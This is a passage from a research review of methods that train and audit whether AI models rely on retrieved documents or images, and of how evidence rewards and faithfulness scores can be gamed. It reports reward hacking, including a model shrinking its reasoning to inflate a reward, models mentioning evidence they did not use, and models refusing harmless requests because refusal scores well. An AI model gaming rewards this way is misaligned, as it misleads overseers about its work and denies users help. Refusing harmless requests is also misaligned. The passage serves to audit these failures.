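PAPO's experiments favoured random masking, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with EVAN's result. PAPO's alternative to random masking covered the regions a general vision model marked as salient, regardless of the question, while EVAN covers the regions that most affect the model's own answer. PAPO also uses the masked image differently, comparing the probability of the same response under the original and masked images, whereas EVAN uses the masked image to provoke mistakes.

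The differences in the table are also small enough to be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues calculated the narrow confidence intervals for their main results by testing the same trained model eight times, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. The choice of questions mattered as much as the choice of mask. When they selected the 20% of questions with the highest image-dependence overall, without balancing the categories, average accuracy was 50.3%, the same as for DAPO alone.

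Liu and colleagues also ran a swap test on the smaller model, using Visual CounterFact, a set of images altered to contradict common knowledge. EVAN gave the answer that matched the altered image 85.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for DAPO. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions about object size, where the rate rose from 79.6% to 85.0%. The rate for questions about colour barely changed.

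### Scoring with a separate model

Having a different model measure the gap also stops the model in training from widening it by damaging its own answers. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) trains a model to collect passages from a long document before it answers. A separate model, which training does not change, calculates how much these passages raise the probability of the correct answer. The model in training can't change the probability that the separate model calculates without the passages, so it can increase this part of its reward only by choosing more useful passages.

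The model can add a passage, drop one, or explain how two fit together, and each action earns its own reward. If an answer requires two facts, the first passage may not help on its own, so the model receives further credit at the end for any passage whose removal would lower the final score. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% when trained with MAVEN and 38.8% when rewarded only for correct answers. However, the reward measures whether the passages help the separate model, not whether the trained model's own answer depended on them.

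Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, also use a separate model but remove no evidence at all. Their scorer is an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. It compares the reasoning in each response with each piece of evidence:

grounding = P(evidence implies reasoning) − P(evidence contradicts reasoning)

EvidenceRL's reward uses whichever piece of evidence gives the strongest result, positive or negative, and weights grounding twice as heavily as correctness. It rewards answers that the evidence supports even if they don't depend on it, because EvidenceRL never checks what the model would have answered without the evidence.

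On questions from American bar examinations, EvidenceRL raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that the evidence supported, according to the scorer, from 32.8% to 67.6%. The test had only 173 questions, and training had rewarded the same kind of score. When Tamo and colleagues checked five models with a different entailment model, the share still rose for all five, but by 1.0 to 15.5 percentage points.

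Adding the grounding reward improved grounding but slightly reduced accuracy. In a test on diagnosing heart disease from hospital records, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average grounding from 0.564 to 0.770 and lowered its F1 score from 0.575 to 0.545.

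## Using one intervention for both training and auditing

EvidenceRL's improvement shrank when Tamo and colleagues checked it with an entailment model that was not used in training. The same problem arises when developers use one intervention, such as deleting the evidence, both to train a model and to test it. A good score then shows only that the model has learned to respond to that intervention. To find out whether the model relies on documents or images in ordinary use, developers need a test that training did not cover.

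### Two models that pass the same test

Suppose developers train a model to answer "Canberra" from an intact passage about Australia and to abstain when the sentence naming the capital is missing. The model could learn to check whether the passage names the capital. It could instead learn to spot signs of a deletion, such as an abrupt transition or a pronoun that refers to nothing, and answer from memory when it finds none.

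| Input | Model that reads the passage | Model that spots deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact passage | "Canberra" | "Canberra" |
| Key sentence deleted | Abstains | Abstains |
| Irrelevant sentence deleted | "Canberra" | Abstains |
| Complete passage that never names the capital | Abstains | "Canberra" |
| Key sentence names Sydney | "Sydney" | "Canberra" |

Training uses only the intact passage and the same passage without its key sentence, and both models respond to these the same way. A deletion test uses the same two inputs, so both models get a perfect score. But on ordinary passages, the model that detects deletions ignores the text as much as it did before training.

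A model can take this shortcut without detecting that it is being tested, because training strengthens whatever input feature best predicts the target. Models can detect some interventions, though. In Liu and colleagues' audit of EVAN, for example, responses described the mask covering the image.

### High scores with unchanged predictions

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues (2023) showed that comprehensiveness allows this. They changed how a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative responded to reviews with words deleted. Comprehensiveness rose sharply, although the model's rationales and its predictions on complete reviews stayed the same, with an F1 score of 92.4 before and after. The same thing happened on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where F1 stayed at 58.4.

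| How the rationale was chosen | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 |
| At random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 |

After the change, random words scored 0.65 on film reviews, far above the 0.38 that LIME had achieved with the original model. (The figures for random words are identical on the two datasets, which may be a copying error, but the other methods show the same pattern.)

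The definition permits this because comprehensiveness is the difference between two probabilities, and the model's ordinary predictions fix only one of them. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 once the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the second probability drops to 0, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, although the model handles the full review exactly as before. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states formally that, for a given rationale, the score depends only on the model's outputs on the full input and the shortened one.

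Combining the two standard scores, by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, removes even that link to ordinary behaviour:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(y | r) − p(y | x without r)

The probability for the full input cancels, as it does in SelfCite's reward, so the result depends only on how the model responds to incomplete inputs. Its maximum is 1. On average, Hsia and colleagues raised it from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ.

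They engineered this result, so it shows what is possible under these scores but not that ordinary training produces it. The usual fixes don't rule it out. A model trained on masked text becomes familiar with such inputs but can still detect that they are incomplete. Using a separate evaluator doesn't solve the problem either, because Hsia and colleagues found two simple codes that achieve the best possible scores on EVAL-X.

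Later work extends the result to tests of written explanations. One such test alters the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the alteration. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on any dataset by always mentioning everything in the input, even if its explanations have no connection to what changed its answers.

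### How independent is REAL's test?

Deng and colleagues train and test REAL with nearly the same deletion. Training removes the sentences annotated as evidence, and testing removes the sentences the model cites. On FEVER, the two sets largely overlap because the trained model cites 86% of the annotated sentences.

REAL's training data also makes the shortcut available, because abstention is the target exactly when a document contains a deletion. A model that detected deletions perfectly could decide whether to abstain without checking the evidence. Either reading the evidence or detecting deletions could explain REAL's Immediate Sensitivity of 99.06 on FEVER.

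REAL scored above 92 on three datasets that it had not seen in training, so it did not simply memorise which FEVER documents were incomplete. A version built on Qwen-2.5-7B scored 99.04 on FEVER and between 86 and 95 on the other three, so the effect isn't limited to Llama. But deletion can leave similar signs in any document, and a model that learned those signs on FEVER could use them on the other datasets.

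On the three new datasets, the Llama model's accuracy took about two rounds of deletion to approach zero. This is modest evidence that the model was not only detecting deletions, since a model that abstained at any gap should have abstained after the first round. The verdicts that survived that round may have rested on evidence the model had not yet cited, which would be the intended behavior. They could also come from a model that misses some single deletions and detects more as the gaps accumulate.

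Deng and colleagues also repeated their check of Llama's internal state after REAL training. On three of the four datasets, deleting sentences moved that state less than before toward the one produced by prompting the model to use general knowledge. On SciFact, the alignment measure stayed at about 0.430. They conclude that REAL separates the model's decisions from its memorised knowledge.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the measurements were made on documents with deletions. They also capture the model's state just before it writes its verdict, when that state probably reflects the coming verdict. The trained model is about to write "not enough information", while the model given the general-knowledge prompt is encouraged to answer from memory. A model that only spotted deletions would show the same separation. Measurements on complete documents would be better evidence of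 whether REAL changed how the model handles them.

Three further tests would separate reading from spotting deletions:

- **A swap.** If the document says that Queen formed in Leeds, the verdict on the claim that the band formed in London should change to "refute". Deng and colleagues report no such test.
- **A naturally insufficient document.** A complete article about Queen might never say where the band formed. The test has no such cases, because Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims.
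- **An irrelevant deletion.** Removing a sentence about a concert tour should leave the verdict unchanged.

REAL might pass all three, but a model that handles one kind of missing evidence may not handle another. Li and colleagues' model, which like REAL had learned to abstain, still answered 83% of questions when only part of the necessary evidence was missing.

### Satisfying the reward without using the evidence

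Reinforcement learning provides direct examples of models raising an evidence reward in unintended ways. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which is separate from Tamo and colleagues' EvidenceRL, presents Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement (CED). This method rewards correct answers that become less likely when the model loses information from a relevant region of the image. One version measures the drop in likelihood for the final answer only, and another averages it over the model's written reasoning.

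The model trained on the second version increased its reward by writing less. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, little more than the names of objects. Connecting words depend little on the image, so leaving them out raises the average dependence. CTRL-RAG, which adds up contributions instead of averaging them, had the opposite problem of rewarding longer outputs.

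The version with the higher reward gained slightly less on average across nine benchmarks, 10.6 points against 11.3 for the version that measured only the final answer. But it scored higher on FREAK, 30.4% against 23.1%. FREAK uses images that defy expectations, such as a pair of glasses with only one arm. The shortcut inflated the reward, but it didn't clearly make the model less dependent on images.

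Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied such failures more broadly. Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing the task better. They distinguish three kinds:

- decision hacking, such as refusing harmless requests because refusal earns more
- evidence hacking, in which a model mentions visual details to earn an evidence bonus without basing its answer on them
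- reward-form hacking, in which a model repeats a template that scores well whatever the input

The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward counted the words the response shared with a reference answer. Another added a bonus for naming things in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. A larger model then judged what share of the responses showed reward hacking.

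| Model size (parameters) | Without the evidence terms | With the evidence terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The evidence terms made hacking slightly more common at every model size. With 320 test questions, the difference for the smallest model is about seven responses, so the consistent direction matters more than any single figure. Yao and colleagues report only a combined rate for all three kinds of hacking, with no separate rate for evidence hacking, and the judge's instructions focus on generic answers and needless refusals. The study shows that a crude evidence reward can do more harm than good, but it does not show how often models invoked evidence they had not used.

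On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced word matching with a model that judged whether a response reflected what the image showed. Hacking then fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, which is plausible, but the task also changed. Qwen3-VL-235B both judged responses during training and assessed hacking afterwards, though with different instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce responses that this model rates highly.

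They also introduce a way to find failures that the reward encourages. They take only the questions where the response after reinforcement learning earns a higher reward than the response before it, and measure how common hacking is among them. In several settings, hacking was more common among these questions than in the full set, so higher rewards went disproportionately to bad responses. Developers who train on a probability gap could similarly run a swap on the answers whose gap grew most.

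### Would irrelevant evidence have helped as much?

If training on evidence improves accuracy on an independent test, the model may have learned to use the evidence, or training may have helped for some other reason. A developer can use a placebo to distinguish these explanations, by repeating the training with irrelevant evidence and keeping everything else the same.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan ran this control on HINT and SCR, two methods for answering questions about images (*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, 2020). Both methods train a model to be more sensitive to the regions people consider important. Shrestha and colleagues reversed the importance scores, so that the model learned to favour irrelevant regions, and also tried random scores. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five runs. The model without either method scored 40.1%.

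| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The irrelevant regions helped just as much. This is possible on VQA-CPv2 because its common answers differ between the training and test questions. If "white" is the usual answer to some type of question in training but rare in the test, a model can improve just by answering "white" less often. Shrestha and colleagues found signs of this. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, and both methods lowered accuracy on a related dataset where the common answers stay the same.

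They then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the model's scores for all answers towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

Training on the relevant regions made correct answers sensitive to a relevant region more often than placebo training did, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. The accuracy scores showed neither this small benefit nor how far the methods fell short of their purpose.

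Among the newer methods, EVAN comes closest to including this control. Masking random patches produced less than half of its gain. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing questions at random while still masking the influential patches, which gave an average accuracy of 51.1%, half a point below the full method. However, they report the swap test only for ordinary training and the full method, so random masks might have improved the swap test result too.

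CED builds a placebo into the reward itself. For each answer, it hides the region that probably contains the evidence, then hides several regions of the same size elsewhere, and compares the falls in log-probability:

margin = tanh[(fall for the evidence region − average fall for the other regions) ÷ their standard deviation]

Tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. If hiding the evidence region causes a fall of 0.8, and hiding the other regions causes an average fall of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin is tanh(1), or 0.76. If hiding the evidence region also causes a fall of 0.5, the margin is 0, so a model gains nothing by reacting equally to every hidden region. When the researchers replaced the proposed evidence with a random object, the average margin dropped from 0.268 to 0.015.

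That check shows that the reward can distinguish relevant regions from random ones. It doesn't show that this distinction caused the improvement, because *Evidence-RL* reports no model trained with random regions as the evidence. The closest comparison it reports is for a 9-billion-parameter model, which averaged 73.8% when trained with CED and 61.2% when trained on the same data for correctness alone. But training for correctness alone badly damaged the model, lowering its score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, from 66.2% to 36.0%. CED may have helped largely by preventing this damage, and a reward based on random regions might have prevented it too.

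A placebo for PAPO would mask only patches that don't matter to the question. PAPO's random masks don't qualify because they hide both relevant and irrelevant patches. For REAL, a suitable control would train the model to answer "not enough information" when given another claim's document, much as Li and colleagues did for question answering. Abstention would then be as common as in REAL's training, but not linked to deleted evidence.

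### Audits that read the model's internal state

Some audits examine the model's internal state while it processes an answer, without changing the input. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from this state whether the answer has some property, such as being a hallucination (a statement that the evidence does not support). The probe may learn to recognise something other than the use of evidence, even though it seems independent of deletion.

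*Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (Magata and Shimomura, 2026) tests whether hallucination probes depend on the retrieved text by withholding it from the model that the probe reads. Magata and Shimomura fed prewritten answers through the model with the question and retrieved text, with the question alone, or with neither. A probe that works by comparing the answer with the text should fail when the text is missing.

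On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, one probe scored an AUPRC of 0.97 out of 1 with its full input. AUPRC measures how well a detector finds wrong answers without raising false alarms. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the improvement over the baseline, so the answer text evidently contained most of the clues. That share was even higher when Gemini-2.5-flash had written the false answers, and much lower on TruthfulQA, where people had written them.

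Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with meaningless codes. These controls indicated that the clues came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple error in the procedure. The remaining gap on PHANTOM was small but above zero, so the probe got some information from the question and documents, though a high score alone would not have shown how little.

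*Mirage Probes* has a different problem, because its labels come from an intervention. Its probes try to detect from a model's internal state whether the model answered without using the image in front of it. Since nobody can observe this directly, the researchers also ran each question without the image and used the comparison as a label:

- **Mirage-like:** the model gave the same answer both times, in similar words.
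- **Non-mirage-like:** without the image, the model said that it could not answer or was uncertain because the image was missing.
- **Ambiguous:** the model described an image that was not there, but its answer or wording changed when it had the real one.

They left out the ambiguous cases, since the image might have informed the new answer or just triggered a different guess. Across two models and three benchmarks, a linear probe was right 57% to 75% of the time on matched pairs of responses about the same image, where guessing would score 50%. Probes based on the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 71% to 97%, but an auditor with only one response cannot use them.

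Deletion training would undermine these labels. If a model learned to say "I can't see an image" whenever the image is missing, all of its answers to questions with images would count as non-mirage-like, even if it ignored every image. No mirage-like examples would be left for training a new probe. An auditor could reuse a probe trained before the deletion training, but the deletion training may have changed the internal states that the probe reads. The researchers also leave to future work whether the pattern that the probes detect causes mirages.

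### Choosing an audit that training did not cover

Two results show the value of auditing with a different intervention from the one used in training. EVAN trains on masked images, so its gain on altered but unmasked images can't come from recognising masks. CED hides image regions during training, and it scored 23.1% on FREAK's unusual but complete images, compared with 18.7% for training on correctness alone. Both gains are modest, but they are better evidence of image use than a high score on the deletions used in training.

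A new audit can lose its value too if developers repeatedly choose model versions by their swap test scores, because the test then becomes part of how they build the model. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, saw a similar effect on the HotpotQA leaderboard, where automatic scores for explanations became less informative the more researchers used them. Those scores measured agreement with annotated evidence, not the effect of deletion, but the same pressure applies to both kinds of test. Auditors can reduce it by keeping their test documents private and varying how they edit them.

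The pairings below are inferences from how each training method works, not from an experiment comparing them. Each audit tests for a shortcut that its paired training method could reward.

| Training intervention | Possible shortcut | Audit that remains informative | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete evidence and teach abstention, as in REAL | Abstain whenever text seems to be missing | Swap the evidence, use complete documents that lack the answer, or delete an irrelevant sentence | The first two contain no deletion, and the third contains one that should not change the answer |
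| Swap the answer in a passage and teach the new one | Copy any name or number that seems to fit | Remove the answer but leave a similar fact, such as last year's budget | Copying produces a wrong answer where the model should abstain |
| Reward responses that become less likely without a document, as in CTRL-RAG | Add quotations and document numbers | Swap the fact and score only the final answer | Extra text from the document earns no credit |
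| Reward a difference between full and masked images, as in PAPO | React to masks or to any change in the image | Edit a relevant detail, then separately edit an irrelevant one | Neither image has a mask, and only the relevant edit should change the answer |
| Penalise wrong answers produced from masked images, as in EVAN | Avoid answers that are often wrong | Edit the image so that a previously penalised answer becomes correct | Avoiding that answer now causes an error |
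| Reward citations whose removal makes a statement less likely, as in SelfCite | Cite more text than necessary | Change the fact in the cited sentence and generate a new answer | The answer itself has to follow the cited text, however much the model cites |
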